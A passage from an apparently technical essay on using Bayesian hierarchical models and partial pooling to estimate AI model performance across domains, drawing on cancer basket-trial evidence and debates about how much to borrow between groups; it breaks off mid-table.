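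Thall and colleagues chose the amount of borrowing by considering how much a few results should change the probability that a subtype's response rate exceeds 30%. Before the trial, this probability was 0.45. Two responses in six patients with that subtype would raise it to 0.525. The same result in a different subtype would raise it only to 0.47, about a quarter as much. The borrowing is weak because the prior allows a large spread between subtypes, with τ typically around 3 on the logit scale. If the centre is 20%, response rates of 1% and 85% are each about one standard deviation away.

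Each subtype could enrol up to 30 patients. After the first eight results, enrolment in a subtype would stop if the probability of a response rate above 30% fell below 0.005. Even weak borrowing could change this decision. Suppose each subtype has results from eight patients, with no responses in three subtypes, one response in each of two, and two in each of the other five. Separate analyses would close the three subtypes without a response, but the hierarchical model keeps them open because of the results in the other subtypes. If the five better subtypes instead have two responses in 23 patients each, the hierarchical model closes all ten, including two that separate analyses would continue. Some of the difference may come from the priors, since the separate analyses started from a probability of 0.26 and the hierarchical model from 0.45.

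Simulations with matched priors give a fairer comparison. When the true response rate was 10% in every subtype, the hierarchical design stopped a fast-enrolling subtype early 77% of the time, compared with 67% for separate analyses. In the slow-enrolling subtypes, the figures were 47% and 42%. The benefit depended on the response rates in the other subtypes. As the number of fast-enrolling subtypes with a 30% response rate rose from one to five, the chance of wrongly stopping one of them fell from 9.6% to 4.3%. But when four of the five fast-enrolling subtypes had a 30% response rate and the treatment was ineffective in the fifth, the design stopped the fifth only 67% of the time, no more often than separate analyses.

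A bone marrow transplant trial in the same paper shows a larger effect from pooling, with just three patient groups. The design pooled each group's improvement in disease-free survival over its past results, because average survival had ranged from 5 to 18 months between the groups. If the new treatment helped nobody, the trial stopped early 58% of the time for patients with acute myelogenous leukaemia in remission. If it helped the other two groups but not this one, the trial stopped early for these patients 27% of the time.

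The sarcoma trial had a clearly negative result. *Phase II multicenter trial of imatinib in 10 histologic subtypes of sarcoma* (2009) reports that 28 of 185 assessable patients responded, only four of them with a complete or partial response. Zhou and Ji reanalysed 179 of the patients, of whom 15.6% responded. Among subtypes with more than five patients, liposarcoma had the highest response rate, 24% (7 of 29), while Ewing sarcoma had no responses in 13 patients. Partial pooling moved the subtype estimates towards 15.6% and shortened their intervals.

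These data suit the model unusually well because they show no sign of real differences between the ten subtypes. A chi-squared test on the 179 patients gives a statistic of 6.6, where 9 would be typical if every subtype had the same true response rate. The trial therefore could not show how well the model works when one subtype differs from the rest. Borrowing mattered most for rhabdomyosarcoma, the subtype with the least evidence. Only two patients had it and neither responded, which on its own is consistent with any response rate up to 84%. The conclusion that imatinib is inactive in that subtype rests almost entirely on data from the other nine.

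*The landscape of tyrosine kinase inhibitors in sarcomas* reports that the investigators later added an unplanned group of patients with desmoid tumours, which invade nearby tissue, and that 84% of them had stable disease. Desmoid tumours can stop growing without treatment, so this may be weak evidence about the drug. Even so, including them as an eleventh exchangeable subtype would have moved the estimate for desmoid tumours towards the much lower rate of the other subtypes. Sarcoma researchers kept using the approach, and *SARC009 phase 2 study of dasatinib* describes a trial of another drug with 200 patients in seven cohorts and a similar stopping rule.

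### When only one group responds

In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013) measured what the hierarchical part of such a design contributes. They simulated trials with four patient groups and different background response rates, and compared three designs. The first, Simon's two-stage design, had false-pass and false-rejection rates of 10% and closed a group if too few of its first patients responded. The second analysed each group separately with Bayesian methods and looked at the data more often, with similar error rates. The third added a hierarchical model across the groups.

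When the treatment worked in no group, the more frequent interim analyses reduced the average sample size by 2 to 4 patients per group, and the hierarchical model reduced it by another 4 to 7. When the treatment worked in all four groups, the hierarchical model raised power from about 90% to at least 98% in every group. But when it worked in only one, the three poor results lowered the estimate for that group, and power there fell from about 90% to 65%.

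The size of this loss depends on the design. Zhou and Ji simulated four baskets of 20 patients, with a response rate of 20% where the drug was ineffective and 35% where it worked. They set the passing threshold for a basket so that the chance of any false pass would be 5% if the drug worked nowhere.

| Borrowing | Power per basket, drug works in all four | Power, drug works in only one |
| --- | --- | --- |
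| None | 26% | 27% |
| Moderate | 54% | 27% |
| Strong | 79% | 25% |

Here the only effective basket loses almost no power, partly because borrowing comes with a lower threshold for passing. Without borrowing, a basket passes if the probability that the drug works in it exceeds 0.982. With moderate borrowing, the threshold is 0.946, which offsets the effect of the three poor results. The lower threshold also applies when the drug fails in one basket and works in the other three. In that case, the borrowed results raise the failing basket's estimate and make a false pass more likely.

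## When domains may be treated as exchangeable

Partial pooling moves every domain's estimate towards the same centre. This makes sense only if the evaluator has no reason, before seeing any scores, to expect the model to do better in one domain than in another. Statisticians call domains that meet this condition *exchangeable*.

### What exchangeability means

FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods explains exchangeability with hidden labels. Suppose an evaluator sees the true means of eight domains but not their names. The domains are exchangeable if the evaluator can only guess which name goes with which mean, but not if the evaluator would expect the lowest mean to belong to contract law.

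*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) defines exchangeability formally. The domain means θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same however they are ordered. Whether domains meet this definition depends on what the evaluator knows. An evaluator who has never used a model may reasonably treat its domains as exchangeable, but can no longer do so after seeing it fail at contracts.

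Domains can be exchangeable even when their means differ widely. If half the domain means are 95% and half are 40%, and the evaluator has no idea which are which, the domains are exchangeable. Two domains at 90% and 91% are not exchangeable if the evaluator knew in advance which would be higher, though pooling them would do little harm.

Exchangeable domains are usually not independent, because the evaluator doesn't know their common centre. A high score in one domain raises the estimate of that centre, and therefore the score the evaluator expects in the others. If the domains were independent, a result in one would not help estimate performance in the others.

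De Finetti's theorem connects this definition to the two-level model. If the list of domains could be extended indefinitely and remain exchangeable, the domain means behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. This justifies giving all the domains one common distribution, but that the distribution is normal is a further assumption. Lin and colleagues point out that, under the same condition, no two means can be negatively correlated.

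Exchangeability may not justify partial pooling if the list of domains could not go on indefinitely. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model succeeds 90% of the time in seven of eight domains and 50% of the time in the other, but not which one it is. The eight domains are exchangeable, but the correlation between any two success rates is −1/7. If the first seven domains turn out to have 90% rates, the eighth must have the 50% rate, and partial pooling would wrongly pull its estimate toward theirs.

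### Exchangeable after an adjustment

Evaluators usually know something about their domains, and that knowledge can make it wrong to treat the domains as exchangeable. The FDA gives the example of a drug that should work better in patients whose tumours carry the molecule it targets. The effects in patients with and without the target are not exchangeable, because the effect is more likely to be larger in those with it. The FDA suggests including every known influence of this kind in the statistical model, after which the remaining differences may be exchangeable.

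For a known feature x, such as the typical length of a domain's tasks, the model becomes

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

The evaluator now moves each domain's estimate towards the value predicted from its x. Suppose the average over all domains is 85%, but the statistical model predicts 70% for domains with long tasks. If a long-task domain scores 60% and its own score gets a weight of one half, its estimate is 65%. Moving it towards the overall average would have given 72.5%.

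The feature can also be membership of a group, in which case each group has its own centre. Lin and colleagues use this approach for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They treat the subjects as exchangeable within each of four fields: science and mathematics, humanities, social science, and everything else. They don't estimate how much the fields themselves vary, because there are only four. The drawback of grouping is that each centre is estimated from fewer domains. Other models infer the groups from the scores, but here the evaluator has to choose them beforehand.

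### The case for borrowing

An evaluator who wants to pool scores without any adjustment needs three premises:

1. A common cause produces success in every domain.
2. Nobody knows in advance which domains will differ.
3. The domains are representative of some wider population of domains.

A common cause makes a result in one domain informative about another. Without one, the scores will usually be far apart, the estimated spread will be large, and partial pooling will change little. Errors in the other two premises are more dangerous. When most domains are alike and one known exception has only a few items, the estimated spread can be small, and partial pooling then moves the exception's estimate a long way towards the rest.

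### One mutation, different responses

The vemurafenib trial had strong reason to assume a common cause across its cohorts, the BRAF V600 mutation. *A Bayesian Basket Trial Design Using Local Power Prior* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists the responses in six cohorts. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the normal model from the discussion of partial pooling to the five cohorts that took vemurafenib alone, with the same variance per patient in each.

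| Cohort | Responses | Direct estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis | 6 of 14 | 43% | 36% |
| Lung cancer | 8 of 19 | 42% | 36% |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | 2 of 7 | 29% | 28% |
| Bile-duct cancer | 1 of 8 | 13% | 21% |
| Colorectal cancer, vemurafenib alone | 0 of 10 | 0% | 14% |
| Colorectal cancer, vemurafenib with cetuximab | 1 of 26 | 4% | not included |

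The usual explanation for the colorectal result is that these tumours activate a different growth signal. Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours*, give the example of signals through a receptor called EGFR. The tumour types share the mutation as a cause, but the drug works only if a tumour can't use another signal to keep growing.

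Cetuximab blocks EGFR, so adding it should help if this account is right, but it hardly did in the basket trial, where one of 26 patients responded. Later results fit the account better. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*, a review of treatments for lung cancer with the mutation, reports that none of 18 colorectal patients responded to encorafenib, a newer BRAF drug, while 19.5% of 220 responded to encorafenib with cetuximab. Lefkovits and colleagues, who reviewed 36 studies, report response rates in colorectal cancer of 5–20% for single BRAF drugs and 45–51% for combinations. Most of these comparisons are between separate trials, so the patients may have differed too.

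The premise that nobody knew which cancers would differ was also doubtful. Patients in one colorectal cohort took cetuximab in addition to the trial drug, which suggests the investigators already suspected this kind of resistance. An analyst who shared that suspicion could not have treated colorectal cancer as exchangeable with the other cancers, despite the shared mutation.

The trial had too few patients for its response counts alone to establish that colorectal cancer is different, and the biology is better evidence. A chi-squared test on the five vemurafenib-only cohorts gives a statistic of 8.0, where 4 would be typical if every cancer had the same response rate. Equal rates would produce at least this much variation about 9% of the time.

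Later data suggest that partial pooling improved the estimate for one cohort and worsened it for another. The investigators expanded the lung cohort, and *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a response rate of 37% among 62 patients. If these include the original eight responders, about 35% of the added patients responded, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 36% than to the direct estimate of 42%. For colorectal cancer, the lung-cancer review lists three other studies of BRAF drugs used alone, with about two responses in 48 patients, or 4%. That rate is closer to the direct estimate of zero than to the pooled estimate of 14%.

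Lefkovits and colleagues did not combine their 36 studies into an overall response rate because the cancers, treatments and study designs differed too much. They conclude that the drugs work in many cancers with the mutation, but that how well they work depends on the type of tumour.

### The same weights in every domain

The AI counterpart of the shared mutation is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The largest recent study of how closely performance in different subjects is related, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), analysed the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects.

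Models that did well in one subject generally did well in the others. Across pairs of subjects, the correlation between the models' raw scores ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. Xie and colleagues also estimated each model's skill in every subject and its overall skill, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. They measured how far each subject departs from overall skill with

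discrepancy = √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation, across models, between skill in the subject and overall skill. The median discrepancy was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.994. The maximum was 0.749, for college mathematics, a correlation of only 0.66. Abstract algebra, high-school physics, moral scenarios and a subject called global facts also had large discrepancies.

The median discrepancy is small partly because the method borrows information across subjects by penalising discrepancies, which pushes them towards zero. The large discrepancies are harder to dismiss, since 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places when Xie and colleagues required the models' ranking to be the same in every subject. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. About 98% of the models are community-made variants, mostly of a few closely related base models, and variants of the same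 base model probably have similar strengths and weaknesses.

Scores in two subjects can be highly correlated across models even when each model does much better in one subject than in the other. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in marketing and 50%, 40% and 30% in algebra, the correlation is perfect, but every model is 40 points worse at algebra. Pooling one model's raw scores would give a much too high estimate of its algebra score. Subtracting a reference model's scores first avoids this, since the second model is 10 points below the first in both subjects. Xie and colleagues' results therefore support borrowing these differences across subjects much more than they support borrowing raw scores.

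Lin and colleagues ran six models from the Gemma and Qwen families on all 57 MMLU subjects and found that one model's scores can vary widely between subjects. The best model, Qwen3 8B, averaged 76%, but its subject scores ranged from 45% to 94%. Gemma 2 2B's ranged from 22% to 81%.

To check that these differences were not just noise, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions into halves and scored each half. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of subject scores within each field, and repeated this 500 times. The average correlations ranged from 0.659 to 0.946, depending on the model and field, so a subject that was hard for a model in one half was usually hard in the other.

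Lin and colleagues take this as support for their model, in which all questions in a subject share an underlying success rate, but they say it does not prove exchangeability. Stable differences between subjects make borrowing across them less useful, because they mean that the between-domain spread is real. For Qwen3 8B, the spread is about 12 percentage points after removing sampling error. At that spread, the results from all the other subjects add only as much information as about 13 extra questions in the subject of interest.

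The subject labels also carry information. Xie and colleagues found that mathematics and physics scores tend to deviate together from what overall skill would predict, so anyone who knows this would expect a new model's mathematics scores to stand apart. Even Lin and colleagues' grouping may be too coarse, since it puts college biology with college mathematics, which probably require different skills. Their six models all have at most 9 billion parameters, and much larger models may have a different spread.

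### Why more domains are not enough

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that testing more domains does not by itself resolve doubts about whether the tested domains are representative. He uses *projectibility* to mean whether a result justifies a particular conclusion about unobserved cases.

The problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for emeralds not examined before that date, so examining more green emeralds before then would not help to choose between them.

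A model that passes tests in law, mathematics and programming may be generally capable, or it may do well only on short tasks that resemble its training data and need no outside tools. Testing it on short, familiar questions from ten more domains would not distinguish these explanations. An evaluator can distinguish them by varying the suspected condition, for example by testing longer tasks, or by sampling tasks from the new deployment setting.

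The same limit appears in the two-level model. With k well-measured domains, the variance of a prediction for an untested domain is approximately

τ² + τ²/k

The τ²/k term comes from uncertainty about the centre, and the τ² term comes from real differences between domains. If τ is 12 points, increasing the number of domains from 5 to 50 reduces the standard error only from 13.1 points to 12.1. The formula also assumes that the new domain belongs to the same population as the others, so it leaves out the risk that Reynolds describes.

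Lin and colleagues' intervals show how much uncertainty grows when a claim extends to a wider population. For Qwen3 8B's average over the 57 MMLU subjects, treating every question as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.7 points. When Lin and colleagues treat the subjects as a sample from the kinds of subject in each field, the interval grows to ±4.7 points. Even the wider interval covers only subjects like those in MMLU, so it doesn't apply to a domain such as live conversations with angry customers.

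Correlations between domains can also change. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024, but 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. An evaluator who uses correlations from an older generation of models to justify borrowing information across domains may therefore overestimate how well one domain's score predicts another's.

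A defender of borrowing could reply that partial pooling usually includes at least a few items from the domain being estimated, and that these can correct a bad prediction from the other domains. This is a good reply when the domain has many items. When it has few, the other domains largely determine the estimate, and Reynolds warns that a pooled estimate is not automatically an acceptable substitute for evidence about a sparse group.

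Reynolds gives a made-up example of a legal assistant that drafts memos on employment law for lawyers to review. After review, serious defects remain in 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses and 18 of 200 about how much notice an employer must give. The software, the review procedure and the area of law are the same, but the combined rate of 4.75% doesn't describe either kind of request. Reynolds would allow wider conclusions, but he asks for evidence about each step from the tested cases to the new ones.

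### Eleven languages and a twelfth

The premises can fail together, as in the hypothetical case of a company testing a multilingual model on customer questions. The company requires a success rate of at least 80% in each language. It has tested the model on 200 items in each of eleven languages with plenty of training text. The average success rate is 89%, and the estimated between-domain spread is 2 points. In a twelfth language, with little training text, the company has only 20 items, and the model succeeds on 14 of them.

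The direct estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. With the eleven languages' centre and spread, the weight on the twelfth language's own score is

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.89 × 0.11 / 20) ≈ 0.08

and the partially pooled estimate is 88%. Its nominal standard error is just 1.9 points, so the model seems to pass comfortably. Yet a model with a true rate of 88% would get 14 or fewer of 20 items right only about 3% of the time. FDA calls a clash of this kind *prior-data conflict* and advises sponsors to simulate its effects before a trial.

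The model uses the same weights in all twelve languages, but its performance also depends on training text, and the twelfth language has much less of it. Most people would have expected the twelfth language to do worst before seeing any scores. The other eleven are all well-resourced, so testing ten more languages like them would make the company more certain of the 89% without showing that it applies to the twelfth.

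Adjusting for the amount of training text helps only modestly. Suppose the eleven languages have between 10 billion and 100 billion words each, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the twelfth has 100 million. A straight line fitted to the eleven scores then predicts the twelfth with a standard error of about 7 points, roughly the same as testing it on 20 items at a success rate of 89%. Even this precision depends on the line staying straight across the hundredfold gap between 100 million and 10 billion words, where there are no data.

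The company could instead look for comparable languages. If it also needs scores for five other languages with little training text, it might treat all six as exchangeable and pool them separately. If it needs only the one, grading 100 more items in that language would cost about as much as testing five others and would give better evidence. About 90 items are enough to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80% with the usual error rates.

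### Reasons to borrow

FDA's guidance treats borrowing as something a sponsor has to justify. For related diseases, the reasons it mentions are similar underlying causes and a history of similar responses to drugs. It also lists factors that affect whether existing data are relevant to a new question, and most of them translate readily to AI evaluation:

| What should be similar in a trial | What an AI evaluator should check |
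| --- | --- |
| Patients | Whether users ask for the same kinds of task in both domains |
| Outcome | Whether a pass means the same thing |
| Treatment conditions | Whether the model has the same instructions, tools and settings |
| Measurement | Whether the graders are equally strict and equally accurate |
| Period | Whether the scores are recent and come from the same model version |
| Other care that patients receive | Whether the documents, software or human review around the model have changed |

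Borrowing information across domains can be justified even when they differ in some respects. The FDA describes two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, for which supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed information from trials in adults. Type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children, but the agency's reviewers concluded that the underlying disease process was similar enough in both groups. Evaluators seldom understand the inner workings of a language model as well as those reviewers understood the disease.

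Evaluators can make up for some of this with a record of past results. For each earlier version of the model, they can hide one domain's score, predict it from the others and compare the prediction with the actual score. If billing scores have predicted contract scores well across several versions, evaluators have reason to borrow from billing when testing the next version on contracts. The record is weaker evidence if the next version differs greatly from the earlier ones, for instance because its developer has changed how it reasons.

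The FDA also wants sponsors to choose their sources before the analysis, to include unfavourable evidence, and to use individual patients' data where possible. Individual data let an analyst check whether two groups are comparable and adjust for differences. A drawback of the arrangement that Khodak and colleagues suggest is that customers share only average scores and item counts, which don't allow such checks. An average of 88% on another company's contracts may be useful, but without the items a customer can't tell whether those contracts were two-page leases or merger agreements.

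## How much to borrow: estimating the spread between domains

In the two-level model, each domain's own score gets the weight τ² / (τ² + d), where τ is the between-domain spread and d is the score's sampling variance. The number of items determines d, so the amount of borrowing then depends on τ.

The eight-domain example used to introduce partial pooling shows how much can depend on it. The model scored 52% in one domain and 84% to 92% in the others. The estimated τ was about 0.11, or 11 percentage points, which put the weak domain at 62%. If the evaluator sets τ to 0.05 instead, the weight on the domain's own score falls from 0.68 to 0.31, and the estimate becomes

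0.31 × 0.52 + 0.69 × 0.835 ≈ 0.74

If the company requires 70%, the weak domain fails with the first value of τ and passes with the second, although the 200 graded items are the same. The verdict changes when τ is about 6.4 points.

### Why a few domains reveal little about τ

The eight scores aren't enough to determine which value of τ is right. If the true means follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 4 to 26 points. The estimate for the weak domain would be 75% at the lower end of that interval and 54% at the upper end. The observed scores are less than four times as probable with a τ of 11 points as with a τ of 5.

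The 11-point estimate of τ also depends almost entirely on one weak domain. The other seven scores vary less than sampling error alone would usually produce, so without that domain the estimate would be zero.

Grading more items per domain would not remove the uncertainty about τ. Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, point out that the unit of observation for τ is the subgroup, not the patient. Thousands of items in each of eight domains would give eight nearly exact means, but the 95% interval for τ would still run from about two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. That uncertainty would hardly matter, though, because every domain's own score would have a weight close to one. It matters most when each domain has few items, which is also when borrowing is most attractive.

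With few items, sampling error also outweighs small differences between domains. Berry Consultants, a statistical firm that designs basket trials, gives the example of four tumour types with true response rates of 19%, 21%, 24% and 26%. The standard deviation of these rates is 3.1 points. With 20 patients per type, the observed rates have an average standard deviation of 9.1 points, so most of the observed variation is noise. With 200 patients per type, the average standard deviation falls to 4.0 points.

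### What the prior adds

A Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior distribution, combines it with the scores, and averages the domain estimates over all plausible values of τ instead of choosing one. This accounts for the uncertainty in τ, but when there are few domains the prior strongly influences the estimates, and a reader who sees only the final estimates may not notice.

Three families of prior are common. A *half-normal* prior is the right-hand half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and its scale sets how quickly it falls. A *half-Cauchy* prior has a similar shape but a much heavier tail. With a scale of 3 points, the half-normal puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below 6 points, and the half-Cauchy puts 95% below 38 points. An *inverse-gamma* prior applies to τ², and analysts often set both its parameters to a tiny value such as 0.001, hoping the prior will have little effect.

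Applied to the eight domains, with the normal model and the same sampling variance in each, these priors give the following estimates for the weak domain:

| Prior for τ | Estimate for the weak domain |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform (all values equally likely) | 61% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 points | 66% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 3 points | 67% |
| Half-normal, scale 5 points | 69% |
| Half-normal, scale 3 points | 75% |
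| Inverse-gamma (0.001, 0.001), scores recorded as proportions | 63% |
| Inverse-gamma (0.001, 0.001), scores recorded as percentages | 66% |

An evaluator who expects the domains to be alike could reasonably choose a half-normal prior with a scale of 3 points, and the weak domain would then pass. It would fail under a half-Cauchy prior with the same scale, because that prior's heavy tail allows for the large spread that the scores suggest.

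The two inverse-gamma rows show a different problem. Above a cut-off near zero, this prior gives roughly as much weight to values of τ between 0.1 and 1 point as to values between 1 and 10. The cut-off depends on the units, so recording scores as 88 instead of 0.88 changes the result. As the two parameters approach zero, the prior puts more and more weight near τ = 0, and the estimate moves towards the pooled average of 83.5%.

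Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why the prior can still strongly influence the estimated spread after the scores are in. Chance alone could produce any set of differences between domains, so the data can never completely rule out a spread of zero. His example uses experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test. With a uniform prior, plausible values of τ, the spread between schools, extended to about 20 points. With an inverse-gamma prior whose parameters were both 1, they lay mostly between 0.5 and 5 points, where most of the prior's probability already lay.

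Gelman recommends a uniform prior on τ unless there are fewer than about five groups. With only three of the schools, the uniform prior allowed implausibly large values and therefore too little borrowing, and a half-Cauchy prior worked better. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), he had come to favour a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which the inverse-gamma usually gave more biased estimates of the spread than the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy and half-normal, but also shorter intervals with similar coverage.

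The scale of the prior can matter as much as its family. In the simulations by Zhou and Ji described earlier, the designs with moderate and strong borrowing had very different power when the drug worked in every basket. Both used a half-normal prior and differed only in its scale, which was 3 logit units for moderate borrowing and 0.3 for strong borrowing.

### The objection from Freidlin and Korn

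The usual argument for the hierarchical model is that the data determine how much to borrow. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, tested this on simulated phase II trials, using hierarchical models that other statisticians had proposed and a simpler method that pools the subgroups. They concluded that the outcome data contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. Chu and Yuan summarise this result as applying to trials with ten or fewer subgroups, where the hierarchical model can't estimate τ accurately and false passes rise substantially.

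Freidlin and Korn accept that simple pooling may be useful when there is a strong scientific reason to expect the same activity in every subgroup. Zhou and Ji describe such a case, a trial of larotrectinib, which blocks the proteins produced by a rare gene fusion. The investigators analysed 55 patients with 12 types of cancer as a single group. The response rate was 75%, and regulators approved the drug for tumours with the fusion wherever they occur. The decision to pool came from the biology, since there were fewer than five patients per cancer type on average.

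Chu and Yuan tested the objection by simulating trials with four baskets, each with up to 30 patients and interim analyses after 10 and 20. A response rate of 20% counted as failure and 35% as success. They set each design's passing threshold so that a basket would have a 10% chance of a false pass if the drug worked in none of them, then ran 5,000 simulated trials for each set of true rates. One hierarchical design used an inverse-gamma prior with very small parameters, as in the design by Berry and colleagues, and another used a half-normal prior.

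| True response rates | Result | Separate analyses | Inverse-gamma prior | Half-normal prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% in all four baskets | Power | 72% | 97% | 95% |
| 35% in one, 20% in three | Power | 72% | 57% | 65% |
| 35% in one, 20% in three | False passes per failing basket | 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 45% in two, 20% in two | False passes per failing basket | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 45% in three, 20% in one | False passes per failing basket | 10% | 55% | 49% |

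The last row matters most for AI evaluation because a common worry is that a model works in most domains but fails in one. With the inverse-gamma prior, the failing basket passed more than half the time.

Chu and Yuan attribute the false passes to poor estimates of the spread. The true value of τ² was zero when the drug worked in all four baskets and about 0.4 when it worked in two. After ten patients per basket, the half-normal design's average estimates were 0.18 and 0.30, so it could barely distinguish the two cases. By the end of the trial, the averages were 0.10 and 0.45. Although the second estimate was then about right, a third of the baskets where the drug didn't work still passed.

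Part of the increase would occur even with the correct τ, because the model would still borrow. With a τ² of 0.4 and 30 patients, the model moves a failing basket about a third of the way towards the centre. By a rough calculation, the false-pass rate would be about 18% even if the analyst knew τ and the centre exactly. The rest of the increase probably comes from trials in which the estimated spread was too small. Chu and Yuan's remedy replaces the prior with a formula that sets τ² from a test of how much the baskets differ (discussed with other models that limit borrowing to similar domains).

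### The case for borrowing anyway

Defenders of the hierarchical model reply that separate analyses can also mislead when samples are small. The highest of several observed rates is usually too high and the lowest too low, and Berry Consultants argues that moving the rates closer together corrects for this. The firm adds that good results in several groups are evidence that the drug works, and that separate analyses leave this evidence out. It concedes that the model performs poorly when all groups but one are alike, a situation it calls a "nugget".

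Zhou and Ji defend borrowing by arguing that likelier scenarios should count for more when judging a design. An analyst who chooses a prior that favours borrowing believes the baskets are probably similar, so the design's performance with similar baskets should carry more weight. The argument holds if that belief is sound, but the vemurafenib trial shows that a plausible belief about similarity can be wrong for one cancer. A low average error rate across scenarios may also do little to reassure a company that must decide whether to deploy a model in a particular domain.

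Choosing a better prior is more practical. Cunanan, Iasonos and colleagues (2017), in *Variance prior specification for a basket trial design using Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, simulated five baskets of about 20 patients, with response rates of 15% where the drug failed and 45% where it worked. They compared 71 priors after setting the chance of any false pass to about 10% when the drug worked in no basket.

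One inverse-gamma prior kept the estimate of τ, the spread between baskets, at 0.11 on the logit scale whatever the true rates were. When the drug worked in four of the five baskets, the true τ was 0.68, and the fifth basket wrongly passed in every simulated trial. With a uniform prior on τ between 0.3 and 10, the chance of any false pass never exceeded 15%. When the drug worked in every basket, this prior gave 98% power, compared with 86% for a prior that allowed almost no borrowing.

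This is a much better trade-off than the one Chu and Yuan found, partly because the gap between 15% and 45% is easier to detect than the gaps they simulated. But it doesn't refute Freidlin and Korn, because Cunanan and colleagues agree that four or five baskets are too few to estimate τ well, and conclude that no prior can be non-informative in such a trial. Their preferred priors rule out very small values of τ or give them little weight, which limits borrowing regardless of the data.

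If the prior matters this much, a more elaborate model may not help. In *A Comparison of Different Approaches to Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Broglio, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared four hierarchical models of increasing complexity, designed for baskets that differ. They first tuned each model's prior to maximise the expected number of correct decisions over six scenarios. After tuning, the models performed almost equally well, and a simple one could match a complex one even when the baskets differed.

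The authors work for AstraZeneca and Berry Consultants, and Broglio helped develop the hierarchical design by Berry and colleagues, but the finding doesn't especially favour that design. It mainly shows that earlier comparisons may have attributed to a model benefits that came from a well-chosen prior. The paper's measure of success, the number of correct decisions, treats a false pass and a wrongly rejected domain as equally bad, which is a limitation for AI evaluation.

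The two sides therefore disagree less about τ itself than about whether to borrow when the data can't determine τ. An evaluator with five or eight domains has to choose how much to borrow, and should do so before seeing the scores. Earlier models can help with that choice if someone has graded them in full on the same domains, because the spread between domains in their scores is evidence about the spread in the new model's.

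### Thirty to sixty domains

With as many domains as Kawano and colleagues have in their two data sets, 34 and 63, an evaluator can estimate τ much more precisely. If all domains have the same sampling variance d, the standard error of the estimated τ² is approximately

(τ² + d) × √[ 2 / (k − 1) ]

where k is the number of domains. Halving the standard error therefore takes about four times as many domains. The table assumes 25 items per domain and the same estimate of τ as in the eight-domain example, 11 points. The last column shows what the interval for τ means for a domain that scores 52% when the centre is 83.5%.

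| Domains | 95% interval for τ | Estimate for a domain scoring 52% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 to 26 points | 75% to 54% |
| 34 | 8 to 16 points | 68% to 58% |
| 63 | 8 to 14 points | 66% to 59% |

With eight domains, the decision at a 70% threshold depends on which plausible τ the evaluator uses, but with 34, every value in the interval leads to the same decision. The prior also matters much less, as long as it doesn't exclude the values the scores support. Kawano and colleagues use a flat prior on τ² in their simpler models. Gelman advises against that prior because it tends to overestimate the spread, but the effect is probably small with 34 domains.

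Even with 34 domains, an evaluator can't estimate a small spread precisely. If the true τ is 3 points and each domain has 25 items, sampling error is so much larger than τ that the simple estimate of τ would be zero about 30% of the time. In those cases the evaluator would pool the domains completely, which does little harm when their true scores are within a few points of one another.

Grouping the domains can again leave the evaluator with too few observations to estimate a spread well. The 34 task types that Kawano and colleagues study belong to five benchmarks, and one of their models estimates a separate spread between benchmarks. As in a small basket trial, that spread is estimated from only five observations. Kawano and colleagues use weakly informative inverse-gamma priors to stabilise the model's estimates.

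A precise estimate of τ may also show that there is little to gain from borrowing. When Kawano and colleagues moved the 34 direct estimates towards a single centre, without using any other information, accuracy barely improved. This is probably because the task types differ greatly in difficulty, so the statistical model gives most of the weight to each domain's own score.

### One outlier among many

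More domains improve the estimate of τ, but they can worsen the estimate for a single outlying domain. Suppose k − 1 domains have the same true mean and the remaining one lies a distance g below them. The variance of the k true means is then exactly

τ² = g² / k

As the number of ordinary domains grows, τ shrinks and the model pulls the outlier's estimate more strongly toward the others. In the table, one domain has a true rate of 52%, the rest have a true rate of 88%, and each domain has 25 items. The table assumes that the evaluator knows τ exactly and that the weak domain's observed score equals its true rate.

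| Domains | τ | Weight on the domain's own score | Estimate for the weak domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12.7 points | 0.75 | 60% |
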